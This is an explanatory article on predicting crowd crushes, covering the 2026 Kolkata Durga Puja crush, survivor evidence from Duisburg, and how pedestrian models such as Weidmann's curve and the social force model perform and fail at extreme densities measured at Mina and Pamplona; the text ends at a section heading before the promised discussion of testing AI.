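# Predicting crowd crushes with models built on ordinary crowds, and what the record teaches about testing AI

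## What a crowd crush is and who tries to predict one

A crowd crush is an accident in which people stand so close together that they lose control of their own movement, and some suffocate or fall and die under others. It can happen at a football ground, a concert, a shop sale or a pilgrimage. The density of the crowd matters more than its size, so a few thousand people in a walled passage can be in more danger than a few hundred thousand in a park. Engineers, physicists, police forces and makers of camera software try to predict when a crush will happen.

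At about half past seven in the evening on 17 October 2026, a crush at the Chorbagan pandal, a popular one in the north of Kolkata, in eastern India, killed 19 people and injured 25. Pandals are temporary pavilions that local committees build for Durga Puja, a Hindu festival the city was celebrating; ABC News' *Stampede at a popular Hindu festival in eastern India kills 19* (2026) put their number at around 3,500. Rain had started, and visitors inside did not want to leave while people outside pushed in for shelter, so the two crowds pressed against each other in narrow passages. Stephen (2026), in *Kolkata stampede*, describes a video in which dozens of people stand trapped shoulder to shoulder in a covered passage between barricades, some holding on to the walls to stay upright. In another video, an announcer tells everybody to leave because the structure is collapsing. The police found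 no basis for that warning, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Kolkata pandal collapse claim unfounded’* (2026).

Every explanation of the deaths is still provisional. On the first night, police said worshippers had fallen on the road. By the end of October, an officer said instead that visitors had gathered at the exit gate, the crowd behind them had grown, and the first person had fallen about 11 feet (3.4 metres) from the gate (Daily Pioneer, *Women congested exit gate to protect themselves from rain leading to stampede*, 2026). The retired judge who heads the state's inquiry inspected the site and found a very narrow entrance and exit and poor lighting, and police told her the emergency exit had been closed. "No conclusions can be drawn right now," she said in Prokerala's *Entry and exit routes were pathetically narrow* (2026). A police source in Prokerala's *Kolkata stampede* (2026) said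 the number of people inside was far above the pandal's capacity, but gave no figure. Investigators are also looking at gate management, rumours and a possible electrical failure, and the state wants their report within three months, according to Chowdhuri's *Bengal Forms SIT to Probe Chorbagan Stampede, Seeks Report in 3 Months* (21 October 2026).

### How people die in a crush

Most of the Kolkata victims died of traumatic asphyxia, according to preliminary post-mortem findings summarised in *Kolkata Durga Puja Stampede* (Sam, 2026). To breathe in, a person has to lift the rib cage. When the weight or push of other bodies on the chest is too great, the ribs cannot rise and the lungs cannot fill, so the person suffocates even with a clear airway and plenty of air around. In at least six of the 19 cases, broken ribs had pierced the lungs.

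A post-mortem shows how a victim died but little about what happened in the minutes before. The best source on those minutes is probably the survivors of another disaster, the crush that killed 21 people at the Love Parade, a dance festival in Duisburg, Germany, in 2010. In *Inside a Life-Threatening Crowd*, Sieben and Seyfried (2023) analysed 136 statements drawn at random from roughly 900 that visitors in the crush had given to the police. They split the statements into short units and sorted these by topic, so their figures count mentions, not people. Breathing problems came up 61 times, fainting 60 times and wave-like movements of the crowd 55 times. In 34 passages, witnesses described people falling over one another into a pile.

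In a loose crowd, a person who stumbles can recover with a quick step. In a very dense crowd, there is no room to step or bend the upper body, so a push passes from one body to the next as a wave. Sieben and Seyfried found four reasons why people fell in these waves: they had fainted, they had no space to regain their balance, someone was already lying at their feet, or the wave suddenly changed direction. A fall leaves a hole, and the people at its edge are pushed from behind with nothing in front to lean against. When their strength gives out, they fall in too. Witnesses described 30 to 40 people stuck in one pile, which hardly loosened even after the crowd around it had thinned.

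All this happens slowly. One witness described tilting towards the ground bit by bit under the weight of others. The authors suspect this makes such a collapse hard to notice from outside, which is a problem for anyone trying to detect one on camera.

Sieben and Seyfried list it as an open question whether the push of a crowd alone can kill a standing person, although popular accounts often state that a crowd can suffocate people who are still on their feet. Several Duisburg witnesses reported that they could not draw breath while standing, one of them for up to a minute, but these statements come only from survivors. Sieben and Seyfried's own reconstruction attributes the deaths to falls combined with waves.

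### Why researchers avoid "stampede" and "panic"

Nearly every headline about Kolkata used the word "stampede", which suggests running animals and fits only some crowd accidents. Sieben and Seyfried distinguish two kinds. In a crowd rush, people run at low or medium density, often because of a danger or a rumour of one. In Minsk in 1999, for example, a festival crowd ran for a metro station to escape a thunderstorm. In crowd shoving, also called a crowd crush, density is very high and people hardly move. Kolkata may have involved both. Visitors reportedly rushed for the gates after the announcement, but the video of the passage shows people who could not have run. The post-mortems do not settle the question, because a pile of fallen runners also compresses the chest.

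"Panic" is the more damaging word, because it puts the cause in the minds of the victims. Witnesses from Duisburg used it 51 times in the sample, but mostly to say how afraid they had been. Several rejected the idea of a mass panic outright, some of them despite leading questions from the officers interviewing them. The behaviour they mentioned most, 140 times, was helping, such as lifting strangers who had fainted, passing them overhead and sharing water. Hitting, biting and similar acts came up 20 times, as did climbing over people who were still standing. One witness admitted to climbing over others because she thought she would otherwise die. The researchers note that people may prefer to remember the kinder moments, but they found no sign that this had systematically distorted the statements.

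The choice of word also affects what a forecaster looks for. A forecaster who blames panic will want to know what frightened the crowd, while one who thinks in terms of density will ask how wide the exit was, how many people were arriving per minute and who could have stopped them. In Duisburg, fear seems to have come late. Some witnesses thought the crowding was normal for a festival until they saw unconscious people being pulled out.

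### Density, flow and bottlenecks

Density is the number of people per square metre, which is about the floor area of a roomy shower cubicle. The scale below gives a rough idea of how different densities feel. The boundaries between its rows shift with body size, clothing and luggage.

| People per square metre | What it is like |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Free walking: everyone chooses a path and a speed |
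| 1 to 2 | People can still move without touching, but have to steer around each other |
| 3 to 4 | Crowded and slow; the risk is still low |
| About 5 | Moving becomes difficult, and the risk of a crush begins |
| 6 to 7 | Bodies press together, and many people can no longer move by choice |
| 8 to 10 | The crowd carries people along, whether they want to go or not |

Body size explains why the trouble starts at the density it does. Seen from above, an average adult covers an oval of about 30 by 60 centimetres, or 0.14 square metres. Seven of these ovals have a total area of about one square metre, but ovals always leave gaps between them, so adults at 7 per square metre are already squeezing one another. Higher densities are possible only because bodies compress.

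A crowd's average density over an area can seem safe even when the local density around one point is much higher. If 300 people stand on a ramp of 100 square metres, the average is 3 people per square metre. But if half of them have packed into 20 square metres around a staircase, the local density there is 7.5, while the rest of the ramp is below 2. Something similar happened in Duisburg. Most people had their eyes fixed on a narrow staircase, but a few witnesses noticed that space had opened up on the ramp while people were still jammed around the stairs. One of them walked up the ramp and out in about seven minutes, wondering why nobody else did.

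Flow is the number of people who pass per metre of width per second, and it equals density times speed. At a density of 1 person per square metre and a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, the flow is 1.2, so a gate 3 metres wide lets through 3.6 people per second, or 216 per minute. A bottleneck is any place where people arrive faster than they can pass through. If 300 people per minute arrive at this gate, the number waiting grows by 84 every minute and reaches 840 after ten minutes. They can spread out in an open square, but if walls confine them to 120 square metres, their average density reaches 7 people per square metre, even if nobody runs or panics.

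The example treats speed as fixed, but people slow down as a crowd gets denser. The fundamental diagram is the curve that gives walking speed or flow as a function of density, and most crowd planning depends on it, directly or indirectly.

In physics, a regime is a range of conditions in which the same mechanisms govern how a system behaves. People at the top of the table walk, look ahead and avoid each other, while those at the bottom are in bodily contact and are moved by forces they cannot resist. This second state is called the dense regime. A transition is a sudden change from one regime to another as some condition, here density, passes a critical value. The usual comparison is heating water. Measurements at 60, 70 and 80 degrees show how water expands as it warms, but they give no indication that it will turn to steam.

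### Four kinds of tool

The oldest and simplest tool is the capacity formula. Planners multiply the width of an exit by a flow they consider achievable, as in the gate example, to get the number of people who can leave per minute. They can also multiply the area of a site by a permitted density to get the number of people they may let in. They can do this on paper months before an event. The exit calculation is accurate only if the assumed flow and width are, and a single average hides local crowding, such as in the corners of a site.

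Consultants and authorities also use computer simulations. They load a plan of the site, fill it with hundreds or thousands of simulated people, and watch where queues form. Most of these programs are knowledge-based models, meaning that people wrote the equations by hand, using physics or ideas about behaviour, and then adjusted them until they matched recorded crowds. A planner can close a simulated gate or double the number of arrivals and see what happens.

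A learned predictor is a neural network that learns to forecast movement from recorded examples, without hand-written rules of motion. It takes the last few seconds of people's paths and predicts the next few. University researchers and technology vendors build these systems, which need many recordings for training.

In live monitoring, cameras and increasingly drones film the crowd during the event, software estimates density or movement from the images, and control-room staff decide whether to act. *AI Cameras, Drones & 10,000 Cops To Secure Pune Ganpati Immersion* (Shukla, 2026) describes such preparations for a religious procession in Pune, India, on 25 September 2026, three weeks before the Kolkata crush. The police combined the technology with more than 10,000 personnel.

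These tools are decision support systems, which inform or advise a person who then decides what to do, such as whether to open a gate. The response can therefore fail even when the forecast is right. At the Chorbagan pandal the security firm had radios, and investigators want to know where its guards were standing, whether word of the crowding reached them, and what they did about it. They are asking the same about the authorities. A correct warning would have been little use that evening if it had gone to someone who was too far from the gate or did not believe it.

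All four tools share a deeper difficulty with forecasting. People build and adjust them using ordinary crowds, where data are plentiful and safe to collect, but need them for dangerous crowds, where data are scarce. Researchers can record commuters in a station all day, but they cannot ethically pack volunteers at 9 per square metre for two hours to see who faints. Sieben and Seyfried point out that crowd experiments use fit participants for a few minutes, whereas some visitors in Duisburg had been trying to get in for hours. Footage of real disasters rarely shows why anybody fell, because in most of it a person's head is a few pixels and their feet and chest are out of sight. Statisticians call the rare, extreme end of a range of outcomes its tail, and fatal crushes lie far out in the tail of all gatherings. A forecaster who has no data from the tail has to apply rules from ordinary crowds,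 which can work as long as the regime stays the same. If there is a transition between 2 and 8 people per square metre, a simulation that reproduces commuters at 2 might still be right at 8, but its success with commuters is weak evidence that it will be.

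## How standard crowd models work in ordinary crowds

One frequently cited fundamental diagram is the one that Ulrich Weidmann of ETH Zurich published in 1993, drawing on 25 earlier investigations. Johansson, Helbing and colleagues (2008), in *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety*, give the curve as

v = 1.34 [1 − exp(−1.913 (1/ρ − 1/5.4))]

where v is the walking speed in metres per second and ρ is the average density. People with nobody in their way walk at 1.34 metres per second. The term 1/ρ is the floor area each person has, and 1/5.4, or 0.185 square metres, is the area at which everybody stands still. The more room people have beyond that minimum, the closer they come to their free speed, and the constant 1.913 sets how quickly they approach it. Speed times density then gives the flow.

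| Average density (people per square metre) | Speed (metres per second) | Flow (people per metre of width per second) | People per second through a 5-metre corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 5.3 |
| 1.75 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corridor lets the most people through per second at a density of about 1.75 people per square metre. At 5 per square metre it holds nearly three times as many people but lets less than one through per second. Once the density is past 1.75, if more people press into the corridor, fewer get out per second and the queue behind them grows faster. A count at the exit might not reveal the jam, because about three people per second come out both at 0.5 per square metre, when the corridor is nearly empty, and at 4, when it is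 jammed.

In *The Fundamental Diagram of Pedestrian Movement Revisited*, Seyfried, Steffen and colleagues (2005) studied why people slow down in the simplest crowd they could arrange, a single file. Up to 34 students and staff walked round a 17.3-metre loop while a camera timed them over a two-metre stretch. The length of path each person needed, in metres, was 0.36 + 1.06 × speed in metres per second. Someone walking at 1 metre per second took up 1.42 metres, and someone shuffling at 0.2 took up 0.57. The video suggested that people were keeping room for their next step plus a safety margin to the person in front, and that both shrank as they slowed.

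The single-file results, roughly converted from people per metre to people per square metre, matched Weidmann's curve surprisingly well between 1 and 5 people per square metre. Sideways jostling, which can't happen in single file, therefore seems to have little effect on average speed in that range. The curve appears to result from each person keeping a distance from the next.

### How far the curves disagree

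Weidmann's curve is one of several in use. *Evacuation Dynamics* (Schadschneider, Klingsch and colleagues, 2008) compares planning guidelines and field measurements and reports large differences, with maximum flow ranging from 1.2 to 1.8 people per metre of width per second. At the lowest of these rates, 10,000 people would take 28 minutes to leave through a 5-metre-wide corridor, and at the highest they would take 19.

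The sources disagree even more about density. Depending on the source, flow peaks at anywhere from 1.75 to 7 people per square metre, and movement stops at anywhere from 3.8 to 10. At 4 people per square metre, a crowd is at a standstill according to one source, while its flow is still rising with density according to another. A planner who picks the wrong curve could mistake a dangerous density for an efficient one.

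Researchers have proposed many reasons for the disagreement, including body size, culture, the purpose of the trip and whether everyone walks the same way, but none is conclusive. Measurements from the London Underground and the business district of Osaka agree well, which counts against a purely cultural explanation. Body size has better support. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen matched their data from the pilgrimage near Mecca to Weidmann's curve by multiplying the densities by 0.7, except at extreme densities, where the pilgrims never quite stopped. Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement methods, since some studies average over a large area and others report a local value around one point.

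Flow through a bottleneck can be well above the maximum of any of the curves. In one laboratory experiment that Schadschneider and colleagues review, people told to move normally walked through an opening 1.2 metres wide. When the organisers raised the starting density in front of it from 0.4 to 5 people per square metre, the number getting through rose from 1.04 to 3.31 per second, or about 2.8 per second for each metre of width. This may be partly because people spread out again as they enter. Another experiment found around 5 people per square metre in front of a bottleneck and only 1.8 inside it. Modellers therefore cannot simply use the density of the queue to read the flow off a single curve.

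### The social force model

A fundamental diagram describes an average and does not show where in a building people will get stuck, so simulations move each person separately. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) introduced the best-known method, which treats people as if forces were pushing them. The forces represent motives, so a walker who wants to keep clear of a wall moves as though pushed away from it.

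The first term is a drive towards a desired velocity. If a person wants to walk towards an exit at 1.34 metres per second but is standing still, the model divides the missing speed by a reaction time of half a second and accelerates them at 2.7 metres per second squared. The drive weakens as they approach their desired speed.

The second term pushes people away from walls, and it grows exponentially as they come closer. With the published values, the acceleration is 0.34 metres per second squared at one metre from a wall and 4.1 at half a metre. A simulated walker who heads straight for a wall comes to rest about 59 centimetres from it, where the repulsion cancels the walker's drive forward.

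Neighbours repel each other in the same exponential way, but the zone of repulsion is an ellipse, stretched in the direction the neighbour is walking to leave room for the next step. People outside a 200-degree field of view count half as much as those inside it. The full model also includes attraction towards friends or shop windows and a random term for irregular behaviour, but Helbing and Molnár left both out of their simulations.

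*Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, 2000) added two forces that act only when people touch. The first resists compression. If two simulated bodies overlap by a centimetre, it pushes them apart with 1,200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 120-kilogram object. The second is sliding friction, which holds people back as they squeeze past each other and increases with both the overlap and the difference in speed.

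Contact forces hardly ever come into play in ordinary walking. In this model, an 80-kilogram person who is standing still and wants to walk at 1 metre per second has a driving force of 160 newtons. The psychological repulsion from someone in front reaches the same strength at a gap of 20 centimetres, so the person stops before making contact. The gap closes only if the person is in a hurry or there is pressure from several people behind.

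The most famous result of the 2000 paper is that a crowd can take longer to leave a room when people try to move faster. Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room of 15 by 15 metres through an exit one metre wide. As the desired speed rose to about 1.5 metres per second, the room emptied sooner. Above that speed, the evacuation took longer because bodies wedged into an arch across the exit. Friction briefly held the arch in place, and people came out in bursts whenever it broke.

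The evidence does not support this effect as a general rule for crowds at exits, though harder shoving may still produce it. The paper reports that no suitable data on escape panics existed to test its model quantitatively. It tuned the repulsion to a calm flow of 0.73 people per second through a one-metre door, and it gives no measurement behind the two contact constants on which the effect depends. *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023) describes mixed results from later experiments. In one of them, participants who pushed firmly but without aggression got out considerably faster than patient participants. The 2023 paper also points out that desired speed has no clear physical meaning in a jam, where nobody can walk at the speed they would like.

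### Avoiding collisions, and moving on a grid

Another family of models uses no forces and has each person choose a velocity directly. When two people walk towards each other, the computer works out, for each of them, every combination of speed and direction that would cause a collision if the other kept going the same way at the same speed. These forbidden velocities form a cone on a diagram, called a velocity obstacle, and each further neighbour adds another cone. The walker then takes the velocity closest to the one they wanted that lies outside all the cones. Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi (2025), in *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, write the simplest version as minimising ‖v₀ − v‖², where v₀ is the desired velocity and v must lie outside the cones.

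This has a flaw that shows when two people meet in a narrow hallway. If each assumes that the other will carry on, both step aside, both find the way clear, and both step back again. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) removes this back-and-forth by sharing the avoidance between the two, as *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods* (Korbmacher and Tordeux, 2021) explains. ORCA and related models come partly from robotics, and computer graphics artists often use them to animate crowds.

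Cellular automata are simpler still. They divide the floor into squares, usually 40 by 40 centimetres, each holding at most one person. At every time step, each person moves to a neighbouring square or stays put, with probabilities that depend on what Korbmacher and Tordeux call floor fields. A static field leads people towards the exit, while a dynamic field draws them along paths others have just taken, as a scent trail does for ants. If two people want the same square, the program picks one or, with a certain probability, lets neither move, which imitates hesitation and clogging at a narrow door. These models run fast even for large buildings. But with one person per square, the density cannot exceed 6.25 people per square metre, so a standard grid cannot represent the most dangerous crowds.

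### What the models get right

Helbing and Molnár's simulated walkers sort themselves into lanes, although nobody programmed them to. Walkers who meet oncoming traffic get pushed aside until they are behind someone going their way, and then they stay there. With two-way traffic at an average density of only 0.3 people per square metre, about four lanes formed on a walkway 10 metres wide, and more formed on wider walkways. In an experiment that Schadschneider and colleagues describe, two groups of real people passing each other in a corridor two metres wide also formed two to four lanes. Their combined flow was between 1.8 and 2.8 people per metre per second, compared with about 1.4 when everybody walked in one direction.

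The model also reproduces a pattern well known from real doors, in which two groups want to use a narrow door in opposite directions. Once one person gets through, others follow easily in the gap. The group on the far side builds up until it stops the stream and takes over the door, and then the direction changes again.

These successes do not show that a model has the right mechanism. Lanes appear in the social force model, where people repel each other, and also in the floor-field automaton, where they attract each other by leaving trails. Schadschneider and colleagues take this as a sign that lanes are a robust phenomenon. It also makes lanes poor evidence for choosing between the two models, which could make different predictions about a crowd where nobody has room to form a lane.

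The most useful output for safety engineers is the evacuation time. In an example from the same review, a cellular automaton simulated the evacuation of 8,069 people from a hotel. It ran 500 times with different starting positions and chance decisions, and 95 per cent of the runs finished within 8 minutes and 13 seconds. The program also marked places where density stayed above 3.5 people per square metre for more than a tenth of that time, so that a designer could widen a door or stair there.

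Different programs do not always predict the same evacuation time. One comparison found differences of up to 40 per cent for the same building. Another found similar totals for high-rise buildings, but totals that differed by a factor of about two for a single simple room. Total evacuation time may be a fairly easy test to pass. If everyone ends up queuing at the exit, the total depends mainly on the flow through it, so a program can get the total right while being wrong about where people wait and how tightly they are packed.

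### How researchers calibrate the models

The equations don't specify how strongly people repel each other or over what distance. *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment* (Johansson, Helbing and Shukla, 2008) estimates both from three video recordings of everyday or orderly walking: people getting on and off two escalators, visitors in a Budapest shopping mall, and students crossing each other's paths in an experiment. A computer tracked every head. The researchers then replayed the real movements of everyone except one person and used the social force model to simulate that person's movement for 1.5 seconds. They repeated this for each pedestrian and several starting times.

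The researchers scored the model by taking the distance between where the simulated person ended up and where the real one had gone, and dividing it by the distance the real one had covered. An evolutionary algorithm tried many parameter values, kept the best and varied them. The best version of the model had an error of 39 per cent, after the researchers had set aside the more extreme errors. A model in which everyone walks straight on at a constant speed had an error of 66 per cent, and a simpler version, in which repulsion depends on distance but not on speed, had one of 60 per cent. The details of the force law therefore matter a good deal, but even the best version leaves much unexplained. Johansson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to differences between people.

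A broad range of values for the strength and distance parameters also fit each video almost equally well. This is harmless as long as the model is used on similar crowds. But two versions that give the same predictions for people a metre apart can differ for people a few centimetres apart, and recordings of shoppers offer little help in choosing between them. The method also takes a person's highest recorded speed as the speed they wanted, which the paper describes as accurate enough only if density is not too high.

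A larger simulation using the best values came close to Weidmann's fundamental diagram. This is encouraging, since paths lasting 1.5 seconds had led to a realistic crowd-wide average. But the check is not fully independent, because the paper lists Weidmann's curve among the data used in its calibration.

Later work has followed a similar pattern. *Kinects and Human Kinetics* (2012) compared three variants of the social force model using walking experiments in a corridor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence* (2021) scored its parameters by average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the forecast period. Simulators of whole districts need coarser data. *PedNStream* (2026) used 92 pedestrian counters in Melbourne, feeding data from some into the simulation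 and checking its output against the rest. The paper calls this only a partial validation, because the counters do not record where people came from or were going.

Calibration does not guarantee a good fit, even in ordinary crowds. *Improved visual-information-driven model for crowd simulation and its modular application* (2025) compared a social force model with controlled experiments in bottlenecks, corridors, corners and T-junctions. Where the real participants walked slowly, the simulated ones went considerably faster. The comparison was meant to promote a rival model, so the social force model may not have been tuned as well as possible, but planners would least want such an error when people are walking slowly.

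A model can instead be fitted to a fundamental diagram, but the diagrams disagree with each other. In 2008, Schadschneider and colleagues thought the data were too inconsistent for calibrating parameters this way to make sense yet. There is also little data on very dense crowds. Johansson, Helbing and their Saudi co-authors noted in the same year that measurements often stopped at 4 to 6 people per square metre.

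### The assumption the models share

These models differ, but they all start from people who choose how to move. A simulated walker has a destination and slows down or steers to keep clear of others. The contact terms added in 2000 are for moments when this avoidance has failed. Helbing and Molnár wrote that giving their walkers solid bodies would be more realistic but would change nothing, "since the simulated pedestrians always keep enough distance".

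There is good evidence that people in ordinary crowds behave this way. In *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes in the Structure and Dynamics*, Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas (2023) collected people's paths from many experiments and outdoor recordings and described each crowd by two numbers. The Intrusion number measures how far people enter each other's personal space. A neighbour 80 centimetres away adds 1 to it, and one 50 centimetres away adds 4. The Avoidance number measures how soon people would collide if nobody changed course, and it is 3 for a collision one second away.

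The researchers then compared how often two people came within a given distance of each other with how often this would happen by chance. In sparse crowds with crossing paths, distance explained little. People who approached each other quickly began to react from further away, and the pattern became clear only when the researchers sorted pairs by the time left until a collision. In a dense waiting crowd, distance mattered whatever the speed of approach, and people's centres were rarely less than 30 to 40 centimetres apart.

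Cordes and colleagues built a model from only these two tendencies, leaving out all contact forces between bodies. A version that only protected personal space reproduced the waiting crowd well, with an Intrusion number of 14 against 16 in the experiment, but its walkers bumped into each other when their paths crossed. A version that only avoided collisions handled the crossing, but its waiting crowd stayed in its starting positions. With both tendencies, the model also reproduced how two opposing groups form lanes and then spread out again. None of this needed contact forces, so leaving them out is a reasonable simplification for crowds of this kind.

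At these densities, people have enough room to keep clear of each other. At 1 person per square metre, neighbours are about a metre apart. They walk at roughly 1.06 metres per second and need about half a second to adjust their speed, during which they cover some 50 centimetres, so they can see a gap closing and react in time. Discussing Weidmann's curve, Seyfried and colleagues estimate that people walking in the same direction have enough space to avoid contact up to about 2.3 people per square metre, and can hardly avoid it at higher densities. At 5 per square metre, the centres of neighbours are about 45 centimetres apart, and their bodies fill most of that distance.

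## What measurements show when a crowd becomes very dense

On 12 January 2006, cameras on high poles were filming pilgrims outside the Jamarat Bridge in Mina, near Mecca, when a crush began. Several hundred thousand people were waiting to take part in the Hajj's stoning ritual. Helbing and colleagues analysed the video from 11:45 to 12:30, in which ordinary walking gave way to people falling under one another.

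Their software located the people in a 20-by-14-metre area eight times per second, with an accuracy of about 95 per cent. This gave more than 30 million pairs of positions and velocities. The researchers calculated the local density around a point by counting people with weights that shrink with distance, so that those within one metre make up 63 per cent of the total. As a rule of thumb, the highest local density was twice the average.

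### Forty-five minutes at Mina

At first the pilgrims walked smoothly. Streams from several directions merged in front of the bridge, which created a bottleneck even though the entrance was 44 metres wide. Around 11:53, people began to stop and start. The researchers noticed this when they played the video at ten times normal speed and saw waves of stopping travel through the crowd, away from the bridge. *Crowd turbulence* (Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, 2007) gives the time between waves as 45 seconds. The waves went on for more than 20 minutes.

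Stop-and-go waves began when the flow out of the area dropped below 0.8 people per metre of width per second. This fits a theory in which people at a bottleneck get in each other's way, and when some step forward, the gaps they leave travel back through the crowd. The drop in flow also made the crowding worse. Where the local density passed 6 people per square metre, the local flow fell to a third or less, and fewer people left than arrived. In an area 20 metres deep, if the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.4 people per metre of width per second, the average density rises by 1.2 people per square metre every minute.

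Around 12:19, the motion became irregular. The crowd carried people in every direction against their will, sometimes 12 metres or more, and some stumbled. The people behind them could not stop, so they trampled anyone who did not get up quickly. Those on the ground became obstacles for others. The accident began at 12:28, and the area of fallen people kept growing.

The location surprised the researchers because the ground was flat and practically open, and hardly anyone was walking against the flow. The arches of wedged bodies in the 2000 simulations could not explain it either, because an arch 44 metres wide is hard to imagine.

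### Where the standard curve fails

On Weidmann's curve, walking speed falls to zero at an average density of 5.4 people per square metre. At Mina, the local density rose above 10 people per square metre, but the average speed never reached zero. Drivers in a traffic jam stop because they keep a gap to the car in front, whereas people in bodily contact have no gap to keep, and the crowd moves them along.

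Above a local density of about 7 people per square metre, speed stayed roughly constant, so flow rose again with density and reached a second peak near 9. A planner who looked only at flow could mistake this for an improvement. The second peak also means that waves of compression can travel forwards as well as backwards.

The correction for body size from the last section, a factor of 0.7, brings most of the Mina data onto Weidmann's curve, and Helbing and colleagues stress its importance. But it raises the density at which speed reaches zero on that curve from 5.4 to 7.7 people per square metre, and the second peak still lies beyond that. A curve of average speeds also cannot show waves or sudden sideways movements, however it is scaled.

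The sizes of these movements followed a power law. The researchers measured how far people travelled between one stop and the next, and found that a displacement ten times as long was about a hundred times as rare (the exponent was 2.01 ± 0.15). Under this law, a 2-metre displacement is four times as rare as a 1-metre one, and a 10-metre displacement is a hundred times as rare. If every extra metre made displacements four times as rare, a 10-metre one would be about 260,000 times as rare as a 1-metre one, and a safety planner could ignore it. Earthquakes follow a similar law. The measured area at Mina was only 20 metres long, so the evidence covers a narrow range of sizes.

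Helbing and colleagues wrote that no simulation could yet produce both transitions, from smooth walking to stop-and-go waves and then to irregular motion, just by sending more people into a bottleneck. They thought the models of panicking crowds left out something important. When crowding becomes unbearable, people push harder to gain space, which adds energy to the crowd where it is densest.

### A crowd that comes back every year

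A very dense crowd gathers in Pamplona, in northern Spain, every 6 July for the opening ceremony of the San Fermín festival, so researchers can repeat their measurements, which they can't do with a disaster. More than 5,000 people squeeze into a square of about 50 by 20 metres, where they sing, drink and wait for noon. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the crowd from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025).

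A neural network counted heads in the images and came within 5 per cent of a count by hand. To measure movement, the researchers compared small patches of successive images, a technique engineers use to map currents in fluids. It gives the crowd's velocity at each point without tracking individuals.

The average density rose steadily through the last hour to nearly 6 people per square metre, with local values up to 9. But the movement stayed weak until about half an hour before noon, when the average density reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre. It then grew, with bursts of stronger motion, and people within about 10 metres of each other now moved in the same direction. Gu and Guiselin, in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, estimate that about 500 people, with a combined mass of several dozen tonnes, moved together in this way.

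The direction in which people moved turned gradually and came back to where it started after about 18 seconds. A person carried along at 0.2 metres per second would trace a circle a little over a metre across in that time. The researchers could tell that people were moving in loops because their speed did not rise and fall with the same rhythm, as it would if they were swaying back and forth and stopping at each end. Clockwise and anticlockwise loops were equally common, so right-handedness or a habit of passing on one side cannot be the cause. No music or announcement set the rhythm, and 18 seconds is much longer than any movement a human body makes by itself.

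Gu and colleagues also plotted local speed against local density and found no relation. They concluded that the fundamental diagram does not apply to this crowd. In the *Nature* *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that an average curve can still exist when speeds scatter widely around it. Weidmann's curve describes people who are walking somewhere, and nobody in the square was. The finding therefore limits where planners can use such a curve, but it is little evidence about whether the curve is right for a corridor.

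### Why the crowd goes round

Gu and colleagues explain the loops with friction and confinement. When two people push each other, the forces on them are equal and opposite, so they cancel out across the group. Shoving between neighbours can therefore squeeze a group but cannot set all of it in motion. That takes a force from the ground, acting through people's feet, or from the walls, acting through the bodies in between.

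The theory treats a large group as a single object with velocity v and displacement u from its resting place:

dv/dt = −γv + p − ku

The term −γv is drag, which slows the group down. The term −ku is the resistance of the walls and the packed bodies, which grows with displacement as the pull of a spring does. The remaining term, p, is the push that people produce with their feet, and it changes over time:

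dp/dt = −γₚp + γₚβv − α²(p × v) × p

On the right-hand side of the equation, the first term makes the push fade. The second renews it in the direction of movement, roughly as if people whom the crowd carries to the left also stepped to the left. The last term turns the push away from the direction of movement. Stepping is only an illustration, because Gu and colleagues derived the equation from symmetry and did not observe how people step.

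If β is smaller than γ + k/γₚ, a shove dies out and the crowd comes to rest. If β is larger, movement produces more push than drag and confinement can absorb. The group cannot stay at rest, and the walls stop it from running off. The velocity keeps turning towards the push while the push keeps turning away, so the group goes round. These equations do not yield a density of 4. To match the measurements, β has to increase as the crowd gets denser, and the theory does not explain why this should happen at a particular density.

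The theory does explain why the time per loop depends on the width of the space. At the threshold, the frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness k. A wide crowd is softer than a narrow one, just as a wide trampoline gives more in the middle. For an elastic sheet fixed at its edges, doubling the width cuts the stiffness to a quarter, which halves the frequency and doubles the time per loop.

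Soon after noon, security staff split the crowd to make way for an orchestra, which allowed a test of this rule. The crowd had been 23.1 metres across at its narrowest, and the two parts were 10.0 and 9.1 metres across. Both parts kept moving in loops, but faster. Under the rule, the time per loop should have fallen from 18 seconds to about 8 in the wider part and 7 in the narrower one, and the observed motion agreed closely.

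A newer theory, presented in *Active elastic theory of self-aligning solids* (Kammeraat and Henkes, 2026), treats the crowd as an elastic solid in which each member turns towards the total force acting on it. The corresponding term in Gu's equation has the opposite sign and turns the push away from the movement. Both theories produce loops in a confined crowd, so we cannot tell from the loops alone which sign is right.

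The model in *When legs and bodies synchronize* (Chatagnon, Chraibi and colleagues, 2026) has no walls. Each simulated person has an upper body and a pair of legs. When the body tips away from the legs, it tends to fall further, and the legs move to get back underneath it. Neighbours push one another at both levels. The researchers put 196 simulated people in a 7-by-7-metre area, where anyone who leaves on one side comes back in on the other. When people recovered their balance slowly, the whole crowd moved in loops, each taking about 12 seconds. When they recovered faster, waves ran through the crowd, similar to those seen at an Oasis concert in 2005. In this model, the loops come from people losing and regaining their balance, which fits what survivors of crushes describe, but the researchers have not yet calibrated the model against recordings.

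Researchers could choose between these explanations by filming similar crowds in spaces of different widths. The evidence from Pamplona so far favours confinement, although the crowd's behaviour there also changed, from waiting before noon to celebrating to live music afterwards.

### Turbulent or periodic?

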